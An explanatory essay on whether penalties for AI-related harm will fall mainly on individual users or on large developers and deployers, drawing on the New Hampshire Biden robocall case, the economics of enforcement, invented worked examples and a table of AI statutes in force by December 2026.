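# Whether enforcement against AI harm will fall on individual users or on powerful institutions

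## Who can be punished for AI harm, and how a skew would be measured

Enforcement against AI harm means the prosecutions, fines, lawsuits and settlements that follow when a person uses an AI system to break the law, or when an organisation's system deceives, injures or wrongly rejects someone. Much of it relies on law that predates these systems, such as the rules on fraud, negligence, defamation and telephone calls. Legislators are quickly adding new laws. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150.

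Several parties usually contribute to a single harm, and enforcers cannot pursue them all. The person who typed the prompt is often easier to find and convict than the company or agency whose system they used. Some observers therefore expect penalties to fall mostly on individual users while large organisations face little scrutiny. Others expect enforcers to focus on the large organisations, and some think users should be the main targets.

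Here, a *user* is someone who operates an AI system for their own purposes, lawful or not. A *developer* builds the system or sells access to it. A *deployer* is an organisation, private or public, that uses AI in its dealings with people, for example to screen job applicants or decide welfare claims. *Institutions* are large developers and deployers, including government agencies.

### The New Hampshire robocall

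On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them to "save your vote for the November election". The fullest account is the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the penalty decision of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone services.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and sent it to a street magician who was experienced with AI tools. The magician used voice software from the start-up ElevenLabs to make two recordings, which he returned the same day for $150. Kramer had approached Voice Broadcasting, a mass-calling firm, the day before. Over the weekend he sent the firm the recording and a list of likely Democratic voters, and told it to display the telephone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.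 Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership. CyberScoop reported that Lingo Telecom, a carrier, told the FCC it had put 3,978 of them onto the telephone network.

ElevenLabs was the developer. The magician operated the software, but for purposes of blame Kramer was the user, because he wrote the words, paid for the audio and chose the audience. The telephone companies were neither developers nor users. Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI supply chain into seven stages, from chip makers to end users, with a separate stage for businesses like these, which distribute the AI's output but do not make the AI.

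The affair had no deployer, whereas Air Canada was the deployer of the chatbot it put on its website to answer customers' questions. The chatbot gave a traveller wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

### The channels of enforcement

Criminal prosecution carries the heaviest penalties and requires the most from the enforcer. New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression, each punishable by up to seven years in prison, and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted ordering the calls and told the jury they were a wake-up call about AI. The defence argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, and that nobody had impersonated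 a candidate because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the race (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count (NHPR, 2025, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*).

Users are the simplest criminal defendants. According to the lawyers' guide in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, someone who sets out to deceive with an AI tool is as guilty as someone who does it by other means. Developers are much harder to convict. To show that a company aided a customer's crime, prosecutors must prove that it intended the crime to succeed. Knowing that some customers misuse a general-purpose product is not normally enough.

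The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. Its staff verified 3,000 of the calls, and the commissioners set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence under that statute does not depend on the content of a call. The cloned voice helped to prove Kramer's intent, but he could have faced the same charge if a human mimic had read the same script behind the same false number. An enforcer also cannot use a caller ID case to reach the company that made the voice software.

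The FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine against the carrier, Lingo, which had labelled the calls with the highest level of caller-ID assurance, making other carriers less likely to catch them. Lingo said in a statement carried by Fortune (2024) that it had no part in producing the calls. It settled in August 2024 for $1 million and promised stricter checks on its customers.

Kramer, the user in the New Hampshire case, drew a penalty six times the carrier's, but only the carrier agreed to pay. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not, and the FCC's order alone does not oblige him to. In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the agency's power to issue such orders without a jury because they do not bind anyone to pay. That obligation arises only after a new jury trial in a later enforcement case, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture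 Orders* (2026). Enforcement can take years. The FCC fined another robocaller, Scott Rhodes, $9.9 million in January 2021. The Justice Department sued to recover the money that September, and the litigation was still running in October 2023, according to the department's *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction Against Man*.

State attorneys general combine several of these powers. New Hampshire's attorney general ordered Life Corporation to stop violating election law, worked with the FCC on the investigation and announced the criminal charges. State attorneys general can also act against developers where a statute allows it. Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue AI developers for up to $1 million if they fail to report safety incidents or to follow their own published safety frameworks.

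Injured people can sue without waiting for a public enforcer where the law gives them a *private right of action*. Three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and Life. The acquittal did not prevent this because, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains, civil plaintiffs need only show that their account is more likely true than not. The magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each voter: $500 under federal telephone law and $2,000 under two state election laws, all tripled because Kramer acted knowingly. Judge Steven McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved the award on 20 November, along with an injunction against similar calls.

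That judgment is a weaker precedent than its result suggests. Kramer never appeared, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as conceded rather than testing them. Courts also disagree on whether private people may sue under the Voting Rights Act provision at issue, and the magistrate judge assumed they could without deciding the question. Lingo settled and left the case. The League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025) reports that Voice Broadcasting and Life acknowledged that the calls "had the potential to intimidate voters" and accepted a compliance plan. It mentions no payment.

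ElevenLabs was not a defendant in the suit, and the FCC's order imposed nothing on it. The company suspended the account behind the recording, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024), and changed its policy on impersonating public figures in February 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*. The magician, the only person who operated the tool, was not a target of the fine or the suit either.

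The remaining channel is professional discipline, which did not apply here because political consultants hold no licence. It does apply to lawyers, doctors and other licensed professionals. A lawyer has to check citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model, and one who files invented cases can be sanctioned under rules that predate AI. Because licences mostly belong to people rather than institutions, professional discipline falls mostly on individuals.

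### Where cases drop out

A violation leads to a sanction only if it is detected, investigated and charged. The share of violations that drop out at each stage differs between users and institutions.

*Detectability* is how easily an enforcer can learn that a violation happened and who committed it. The robocall was about as easy to detect as an offence can be. Confused voters rang the number on their screens, the former party chair had received 11 calls by about eight that evening, and the state attorney general's office had a complaint the next morning. When a hiring program screens out an applicant, however, the rejection looks like any other, and the applicant may never suspect the software. Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar distinction within the regulation of developers. An official can easily check whether a company submitted a model for review before release, but finding out whether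 its internal safety practices match its public commitments takes whistleblowers, audits or long investigations. Users can be hard to catch too, especially those who work through automated anonymous accounts, foreign servers or encrypted services.

The New Hampshire investigation went quickly because each company in the chain kept records and named the next. An industry tracing group identified Lingo, Lingo named Life, and Life named Voice Broadcasting and its client. Kramer had assured the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call. The FCC sent Lingo a cease-and-desist letter within sixteen days of the calls.

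The next stage is *case selection*, in which an enforcer chooses which suspected violations to investigate, charge and settle. A preference for cases that are easy to prove can influence these choices. Prosecutors decided against charging Uber at this stage after the fatal crash of one of its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. After examining the evidence, they found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part in 2019 but left open a case against the backup driver. They charged the driver the following year for watching a streamed show at the wheel, and the driver later pleaded guilty.

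Defendants of every size can also avoid conviction after being charged, as Kramer did. The Justice Department indicted FedEx in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, but dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had voiced doubts that the government could prove intent. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million.

### Who counts as an individual

The word "individual" covers both a teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate and a chief executive. When federal prosecutors brought down Backpage, a classified-advertising site known for prostitution ads, two of its officers pleaded guilty, including the chief executive, and a court convicted three more. All five were legally individuals, but they had run the company and were prosecuted over how it made its money. Counting their convictions with the teenager's as "enforcement against individuals"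 would hide any difference in how enforcement treats users and institutions. Uber's backup driver is also hard to classify, because the driver worked for an institution but had no say in how it built or tested the car.

Small firms are a third group. Kramer, for example, owned a business that specialised in getting out the vote. A two-person app maker is legally a company, but it has far less money, legal support and political influence than a large institution. If a regulator fined 20 such firms in a year, it could report 20 actions against AI companies even if it had taken none against a large developer or deployer. Classifying targets by role and size, rather than by legal form, avoids counting small firms as powerful institutions.

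### Three measures of skew

*Enforcement skew* is a gap between a group's share of sanctions and its share of a stated benchmark, such as offences or harm. The choice of benchmark can change which group appears to be punished disproportionately.

Suppose 1,000 users break the law with AI and cause 1,000 units of harm between them, while 10 institutions break it and cause 9,000 units. Enforcers sanction 95 of the users and 5 of the institutions.

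| Measure (invented figures) | Users | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all sanctions | 95% | 5% |
| Share of the group's violators who receive a sanction | 9.5% | 50% |
| Sanctions per 1,000 units of harm | 95 | about 0.6 |

Measured by share of sanctions, enforcement falls overwhelmingly on users. That share accurately describes the caseload, which matters to defence lawyers and court administrators, but it cannot establish a skew without a benchmark to compare it with.

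In this example, however, an institution that breaks the law is more than five times as likely to be caught and sanctioned as a user who does. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to offend and to anyone who thinks equal offenders should run equal risks. Users make up 99% of violators and receive 95% of sanctions, so under the definition they are slightly under-represented.

Users fare far worse when sanctions are measured against harm, since they cause 10% of the damage but receive 95% of the sanctions. Per unit of harm, users receive about 170 times as many sanctions as institutions. This ratio is the relevant one for people who want enforcement to follow the damage. It can be high even when enforcers treat every violator alike, because one institution can do as much damage as hundreds of users but counts as only one violator.

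All of these measures are counts, so a warning letter is weighted the same as a ruinous fine. If each sanctioned user in the example paid $10,000 and each institution $10 million, users would receive 95% of the sanctions but pay less than 2% of the money. The measures also can't show whether a skew is deserved, because that depends on who was to blame.

### The missing denominators

The example works because the number of violators and the harm they did are given. Real enforcers know whom they sanctioned but not how many others offended undetected, and this missing information weakens each measure in a different way.

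Dividing the number punished by the number of known violators overstates the risk of punishment for both groups, and overstates it most for the group whose offences are better hidden. If another 9,000 users had offended undetected, the users' figure would fall from 9.5% to 0.95%, and if another 40 institutions had, theirs would fall from 50% to 10%. The harm measure also depends on what has been detected, and it requires someone to rate harms as different as a fake presidential phone call and a wrongly refused benefit on one scale. Even in the robocall case, where investigators had the calling firm's records, the FCC based its fine on fewer than a third of the calls, and nobody established how many voters stayed at home.

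The share of sanctions omits offences that nobody detects, although it looks safer because it needs only a list of outcomes. A record of 95 users and 5 institutions could mean that prosecutors knew about many guilty institutions and let them go, or that they charged every institution they heard of and heard of only five. Enforcers would need to change how they choose cases in the first situation, and find a better way to learn what institutions do in the second. One way to tell the two apart is to inspect people and organisations picked at random and compare the findings with what enforcers had already caught.

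## The forecast that individual users will be the main targets

Those who expect enforcement to fall mainly on users think enforcers will learn of few institutional violations and will drop many of the ones they do learn of, because convicting a user costs much less. An honest prosecutor with a small budget and a need to show results could end up bringing the same cases as one who favours large companies.

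Early impressions fitted the forecast. *AI and the Law*, a commentary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery from around December 2024, reported that prosecutors had spent the past year on crimes committed with AI rather than on how companies developed the technology. This was one firm's view of a young field, and the case for the forecast depends more on the reasons the pattern might last.

### The evidence users leave behind

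Someone who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, or makes a fake nude of a classmate, usually harms a particular person, who can go to the police and often still has the recording or image. Investigators then need to identify the offender. Many commercial AI services require an account, so the provider may hold an email address, payment details and a log of what the user typed and when. The typed instructions can also help prove intent, which is hard to establish against a developer. Curl and Rozenshtein add that online marketplaces, gig-work sites and social networks keep records that investigators can use to reconstruct how a harm happened.

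Providers can also alert the authorities before any victim complains. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, once they know of it, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to police. The law doesn't require them to search for it, though many do. A report can include the account details of the person responsible, so the police may start with a suspect as well as an offence, and the company has borne most of the cost of detection.

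A duty to monitor users would produce more such reports, and legislators could model it on the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks report suspicious transactions. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar rule for platforms that sell chemicals, laboratory equipment and other sensitive goods. These duties make companies report on their customers, who see very little of what happens inside the companies. Developers must report some of their own failures, for example under California's SB 53, but the company that risks the penalty is also the one that has to recognise and describe the incident.

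Provider records do not help enforcement against someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a private computer. The forecast therefore applies mainly to users of hosted services and to people careless enough to use their own accounts.

### Why institutional harm is harder to prove

If a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses one applicant in fifty, those applicants are as unlikely to suspect the software as people rejected by a hiring program. To find the pattern, someone needs the agency's records on thousands of people, or an insider who has seen them.

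Even with the records, the parties can argue over what the numbers mean. Curl and Rozenshtein report that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. A company accused of bias under one definition may be able to show that its system is fair under another. It is much harder to raise that kind of dispute about an image of a recognisable teenager.

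Responsibility is also easier to shift to others. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a chatbot that produces plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the chatbot could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the answer elsewhere, so each can blame the others. The people harmed may not sue, because each loss can be too small to justify it even when the total is large.

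### How large defendants fight

An institution that does face a case usually has more advantages than a user would. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter explained why money is only part of the reason. He divided the parties to lawsuits into *one-shotters*, who rarely deal with the courts, and *repeat players*, who do so constantly. A person accused of a crime is normally a one-shotter, while insurance companies, finance companies and prosecutors are repeat players. Parties fall on a scale between the two types, and repeat players have the advantage because they can plan for a long series of cases and have little at stake in any one of them.

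A repeat player drafts the contracts and builds the records before any dispute begins. It has specialists, and its staff come to know the officials who run the courts. It can also take legal risks that would be reckless for someone who would be ruined by losing.

Galanter argues that repeat players' most important advantage is that they can "play for rules", settling cases that seem likely to produce a bad precedent and fighting those likely to produce a good one. He cites a study of American carmakers whose dealers sued them under a new statute. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later disputes. Courts have answered few questions about liability for AI, so developers probably have a similar reason to spend more on early cases than the sums in dispute justify.

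Enforcers are repeat players too, and this affects which opponents they prefer. Galanter lists prosecutor against accused as a contest between a repeat player and a one-shotter, but regulator against regulated firm as one between two repeat players. An agency that moves from pursuing users to pursuing institutions gives up much of its advantage as a repeat player.

It doesn't become the underdog, however. *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, a later review of this research, reports that governments have generally done better in litigation than businesses, which have done better than individuals. These results cover only disputes that someone took to court, so they cannot show how many cases an agency avoided.

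Large organisations also have influence outside the courtroom. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on Galanter's article, argues that success in court has relatively little to do with why the "haves" do so well in social life. The economist George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) describes how regulated businesses can lobby to limit an agency's budget and can force the agency into costly procedures that leave less money for its other work.

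### How enforcers choose cases

Economists first asked how enforcers ought to choose their targets. Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a society should leave some offences unpunished, because catching and convicting people costs money. His rule is to choose the level of enforcement and punishment that minimises the total loss from the harm offences do and the cost of dealing with them. Under this rule, an expensive case against an institution is worth bringing if it prevents enough harm. Stigler likewise expected a rational state to pursue the people behind larger offences more tenaciously.

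Stigler wrote that real agencies, by contrast, often seek "numerous, easy cases" to improve their record, because they have to defend their budgets. An agency's annual report is in effect a request for more money. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could state that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles. Those totals didn't show how much harm the work had prevented, or whether the agency should have done more or less of it.

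*An Economic Analysis of the Courts* (Landes, 1974) models how a prosecutor divides a fixed budget among cases. The prosecutor tries to maximise total expected punishment, which is the chance of conviction multiplied by the sentence, summed over all cases. At the best division, an extra dollar would add the same expected punishment in every case. The prosecutor's spending raises the chance of conviction and the defendant's spending lowers it. Landes therefore expected prosecutors to drop a case when they see little chance of winning however much they spend, or when the sentence would be negligible. They could drop a case against a guilty company for the first reason if it is rich and has a good defence.

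Landes weighted convictions by sentence because a prosecutor who cared only about the number of convictions would be willing to drop a murder charge in return for a guilty plea to a traffic offence.

Conviction rates can also distort prosecutors' choices. *Convictions versus Conviction Rates* (Rasmusen, Raghav and Ramseyer, 2008) points out that prosecutors can raise their rate by taking only the strongest cases. It compares Japan, where prosecutors won 99.9% of cases, with the United States, where state prosecutors won about 85% of felony cases. Japan had far fewer prosecutors relative to crime, with about one for every 1,166 offences the police cleared each year, against one for every 438 arrests in the United States. Japanese prosecutors took only about 14% of arrested people to court, compared with roughly 42% in the United States. The paper calls the comparison crude, but it fits the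 idea that overstretched offices keep the cases with the best evidence. The paper concludes that elected prosecutors may respond to voters by pushing up their conviction rates, even though this means less punishment overall.

Regulators face a similar temptation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, uses its enforcement statistics to support its budget requests. Velikonja (2016), in *Reporting Agency Performance*, reviewed fifteen years of its enforcement actions and found that the share that were second or third proceedings against the same defendant for the same misconduct grew from 23% to 34%. After correcting for these repeats, Velikonja found that enforcement held steady between 2002 and 2014 but shifted towards strict-liability violations, which are easier to prosecute because the agency need not prove intent.

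Those findings support only part of the forecast. Strict-liability cases can also be brought against companies, so enforcers who prefer easy cases will target users only where users are easier to pursue. Environmental and tax records offer a closer test of whether enforcers choose cases because they are easy.

### A worked example

Suppose an office has 20,000 staff hours a year. All the figures here are invented, although the 90% success rate against users is close to what Rasmusen and colleagues report for US prosecutors generally.

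| Invented figures | User cases only | Institutional cases only |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per case | 200 | 10,000 |
| Cases the office can bring | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success in each | 90% | 40% |
| Expected wins | 90 | 0.8 |

An office that gets credit for wins will choose to pursue individual users. Pursuing institutions is also much riskier. If the office has a 60% chance of losing each of its two institutional cases, and the cases are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) that it will lose both and have nothing to report for the year.

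Now suppose the office gets credit for the harm its successful cases address. Let *U* be the harm in a user case and *I* the harm in an institutional one. An hour on a user case addresses 0.9 × *U* ÷ 200, or 0.0045*U*, on average. An hour on an institutional case addresses 0.4 × *I* ÷ 10,000, or 0.00004*I*. The institutional case takes 50 times as many hours, and the user case is 2.25 times as likely to succeed, so the institutional case is the better use of time only if *I* is more than 50 × 2.25, or 112.5, times *U*.

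Many institutional cases would pass that test. In the earlier invented example, the average institution did 900 times as much harm as the average user. At that ratio, the two institutional cases would be expected to address 720 times the harm done by an average user, and the hundred user cases only 90 times. An office that counts wins would still choose the user cases, because it ignores harm. But if an institution had done only 50 times as much harm as a user, an office following Becker's rule to reduce harm should prosecute users instead.

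Settlement changes the result more than any plausible change in the chance of winning a trial. If the institution would settle after 2,000 hours of work, and the office had a 95% chance of reaching that settlement, the break-even ratio would fall from 112.5 to about 9.5. The terms might be mild, though. In Landes's model, a prosecutor will accept a lighter sentence in a deal when the chance of conviction at trial is lower.

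The office's choice also depends on how many easy cases it receives. If only 50 good user cases came in during the year, they would take 10,000 hours and leave enough time for one institutional case. Reports from providers would help keep up the supply of user cases.

### What enforcers get credit for

The forecast is strongest where careers and budgets depend on the number of convictions or on time served in prison. Okafor (2021), in *Prosecutor Politics*, studied US district attorneys between roughly 1986 and 2006 and found that prison admissions and total months sentenced per capita rose in their election years. Rasmusen and colleagues cite research finding that chief federal prosecutors who won more prison months were more likely to become judges, while conviction rates and the number of indictments made no difference. Because a company cannot go to prison, a case against one adds nothing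 to prison admissions or months sentenced unless prosecutors also charge its executives.

The result is different if the office counts fines instead of cases. With the fines assumed earlier, $10,000 for a user and $10 million for an institution, it could expect $900,000 from its user cases and $8 million from its institutional ones. The SEC publicises both measures, and for 2014 it announced a record 755 enforcement actions and $4.16 billion in penalties. An agency that wants to report large fines has more reason to pursue large companies than one judged only by its number of cases.

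Some prosecutors also want difficult cases. Landes allowed for this by adding a bonus for the publicity a trial can bring, and Galanter cites the observation that a prosecutor may take a weak case to trial when the offence is serious and well known. Glaeser, Kessler and Piehl (2000), in *What Do Prosecutors Maximize?*, modelled US prosecutors who also care about building their skills. Federal prosecutors choose first and can leave the remaining cases to local offices. In prison surveys, drug offenders who were richer, better educated or in higher-paying occupations were more likely to be in the federal system. This is evidence against the idea that prosecutors simply prefer weak opponents, although even wealthy drug defendants are individuals who cannot defend themselves on the scale of a large company.

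### Laws that make the user the offender

New statutes can further reduce the time prosecutors need for user cases. Nearly all US states have banned AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent, Curl and Rozenshtein report, and more than half prohibit deceptive AI content in election campaigns or require a disclaimer on it. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images without consent. With laws like these, prosecutors no longer have to fit the conduct into an older offence, as New Hampshire prosecutors tried to do with voter suppression in the robocall case. If a clearer law halved the time for a user case to 100 hours, the break-even ratio in the example would double to 225.

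Duties on institutions tend to be vaguer. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and lawyers can argue at length about what is reasonable. The state's legislators postponed those duties until at least June 2026. Enforcing such laws also requires an agency with technical staff and a budget, whereas ordinary police and prosecutors can handle an intimate-image case. Stigler noted that legislators find it easier to adjust an agency's funding than to rewrite a statute. They can therefore leave a strict law in place but fund little enforcement.

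Some user offences can be challenged in court. Federal judges have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws were broad enough to deter parody and satire, so intimate-image laws support the forecast better than laws on political speech do. But one intimate-image law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, applies to platforms as well as users, since it requires platforms to remove the images when someone notifies them.

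### What would count against the forecast

A long list of convicted users would be weak evidence for the forecast, because users far outnumber institutions. A better test is which case enforcers choose when they have good evidence against both a user and an institution but only have the resources to pursue one. The forecast would be wrong if they regularly chose the institutional case and left the user cases waiting, even though user cases take fewer resources.

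Staff time would be more informative than case counts. In the example, an office that spent half its hours on one institutional case and half on 50 user cases would have 98% of its cases against users. If prosecutors and regulators under pressure to show results still put much of their time into large developers and deployers, ease of conviction matters less than the forecast assumes. The same would be true if providers sent many more reports about their users but prosecutions of users barely rose.

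## The forecast that large institutions will be pursued

The opposing forecast is that private lawyers and ambitious officials will pursue institutions because winning those cases achieves more, even though each one costs far more than a case against a user. Convicting a user may take little work, but it usually stops one person and recovers little money. A successful case against a company can compensate thousands of people and change a product that millions use.

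### Users out of reach

Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary enforcement needs a defendant who can be identified, is within the court's jurisdiction, and can be forced to pay or serve a sentence. Many people who misuse AI don't meet all three conditions. Police may trace a voice-cloning fraudster to a payment account on another continent and still be unable to make an arrest. A fifteen-year-old who makes fake nudes of classmates is easy to identify, but juvenile courts generally favour rehabilitation over punishment, and many US states cap what parents owe for a child's deliberate wrongs. Adults may have no money to pay damages. Liability insurance rarely covers those damages, because policies normally exclude harm the insured person intended.

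A company that sells to the public has an address, bank accounts and usually insurance, and it needs the trust of customers and investors. Being based abroad protects a company less than it protects a user. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. A company that ignores the regulator risks losing its European customers.

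Curl and Rozenshtein add that a concentrated industry is easier to police, because an agency has fewer firms to watch and each has a reputation to lose. They also cite research finding that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. When only a dozen companies sell a product, all of them will hear about an action against one, while most users will never hear about another user's conviction.

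### What a lawyer can earn

Many US lawyers represent injured people for a *contingency fee*, a share of whatever they recover, so they earn nothing if they lose. Suppose such a lawyer charges one third, values an hour of work at $200, and has time for only one of two cases. In the first, a user cloned a relative's voice and tricked a pensioner out of $90,000. In the second, a company's AI billing system wrongly charged 40,000 customers $150 each.

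| Invented figures | The user | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss to victims | $90,000 | $6 million |
| Money the lawyer could collect | $6,000 | $6 million |
| Chance of success | 95% | 30% |
| Expected fee | $1,900 | $600,000 |
| Cost of the lawyer's time | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected profit or loss | −$18,100 | +$200,000 |

The lawyer would almost certainly win against the user but would still lose about $18,000, because the user has only $6,000 left. Evidence that made a win certain would add only $100 to the expected fee. The case against the company is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%, because the work costs $400,000 and a win pays $2 million.

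No lawyer would take a single customer's claim for a $50 fee. The case is viable only because a *class action* lets one lawyer sue on behalf of everyone affected. Even then, the lawyer will lose seven times in ten, so this work suits firms that can spread the risk over many cases. Such firms are repeat players in Galanter's sense, and they offset some of the advantage a company has over a person who goes to court once.

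However, companies can often prevent class actions. US courts generally enforce contracts that require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, and such a clause would split the $6 million case back into 40,000 claims of $150 each. The clause would not bind people who never accepted the terms, such as someone whose face appears in a fake image, and it would not stop a public enforcer from bringing a case.

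### Elected attorneys general

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 US states, and many holders of the office go on to run for governor or senator. Suing a company that most voters have heard of brings national coverage and can lead to a settlement that brings money to the state and its residents, while convicting one user does neither.

Okafor found that local district attorneys sent more people to prison in election years, but attorneys general campaign on different results. In most states they leave most ordinary crime to local prosecutors and are best known for civil cases under consumer-protection law. Penalties in those cases often accumulate with each violation, so a company with a million customers can face a very large total.

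Tobacco litigation showed how far states can go in pursuing large companies. Mississippi's attorney general sued the cigarette makers in 1994, other states followed, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Several states had hired private lawyers on contingency fees, so they risked little public money. Even if federal officials drop a case, fifty state attorneys general can still pursue a company with customers nationwide, and they can share the cost of an investigation.

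These incentives favour famous defendants, who are not always the most harmful ones. A little-known supplier of hiring software could do more damage than the maker of a popular chatbot. An attorney general may also hesitate to sue a major local employer. Because much of the publicity comes from announcing a settlement, an official facing re-election has a reason to accept mild terms.

Appointed officials also use famous names. In May 2026 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, wrote to 15 platforms about their new duty to remove intimate images. The recipients included Amazon, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, according to ComplexDiscovery. The FTC also warned 12 websites offering "nudify" tools, which make a photographed person appear naked, but ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* describes those sites as unnamed.

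### One order against a provider

Suppose 100,000 people use an online image service to undress photographs of people they know. The prosecutors' office in the earlier example could spend a year on 100 of them and convict 90. If each conviction deterred 20 others, the office would stop 1,890 people that year. An order making the company block such requests would stop more people than that even if it worked on only 2% of the users. If the order stopped half of them, prosecutors would need about 2,400 convictions to match it, which would take the office more than 26 years.

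The other half might get around the filter or go elsewhere. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new firms can enter a market easily, rules that bind only established firms may push the activity towards less scrupulous ones. An order against a hosted service also does not affect models people have already downloaded or punish anyone for images they have already made.

The EU has just adopted a rule that could support orders of this kind. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the ban covers both tools designed to produce such material and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because they lack reasonable safeguards. The developer of a general image generator can therefore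 break the law without intending any misuse.

### Duties that do not depend on intent

Recent AI statutes avoid the difficulty of proving a developer's intent by requiring companies to take particular steps, such as publishing a safety plan or removing an image within 48 hours. An enforcer then has to show that the company failed to take them.

Some penalties still depend on fault. The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models only for intentional or negligent breaches. For other breaches of the AI Act, authorities weigh intent and negligence among other factors, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in data protection law as requiring at least negligence. It may interpret the AI Act the same way, but negligence is much easier to prove than a wish to help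 a criminal.

The table shows the position in December 2026. "High-risk" systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Developers and deployers | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for the intimate-image and child-abuse bans) |
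| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
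| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Take It Down Act, platform duties | Websites and apps that host users' content | FTC | $53,088 per violation | 19 May 2026 |

Almost all these duties fall on organisations. The AI Act does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that under the Take It Down Act, users can face criminal penalties, while platforms face civil ones.

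The maximum penalties are far higher in the EU than in the two US states. For large companies, the EU limit is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million for breaching a high-risk duty and €1.4 billion for a banned practice. SB 53's $1 million maximum is 0.005% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. California lowered that maximum from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53. New York lowered its limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. At the reduced limits, bad publicity would probably cost a large developer more than the fine.

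Penalties under the Take It Down Act can add up quickly, even though each one looks small. A platform that ignored 1,000 valid requests could owe about $53 million. Violations are also easy to detect, because the victim knows when a platform has missed the deadline, and the FTC (2026) has set up a website for reporting it. Of the four laws, this one best supports the forecast.

### Whether anyone will enforce the duties

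EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because member states were late in setting up the authorities that would enforce them, according to the amending law on EUR-Lex. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the more important enforcer for the largest companies. It has sole responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI built into very large platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers, which include on-site inspections, from 2 August 2026.

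Putting one office in charge should help it build the expertise to deal with a large developer. But it also means that national authorities cannot simply take over the office's cases if it is short of staff. They can ask the office to act, and it then has four months to say whether it will. The amending law calls on the Commission to provide enough money and permanent technical staff. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily supply the expertise needed to oversee AI agents.

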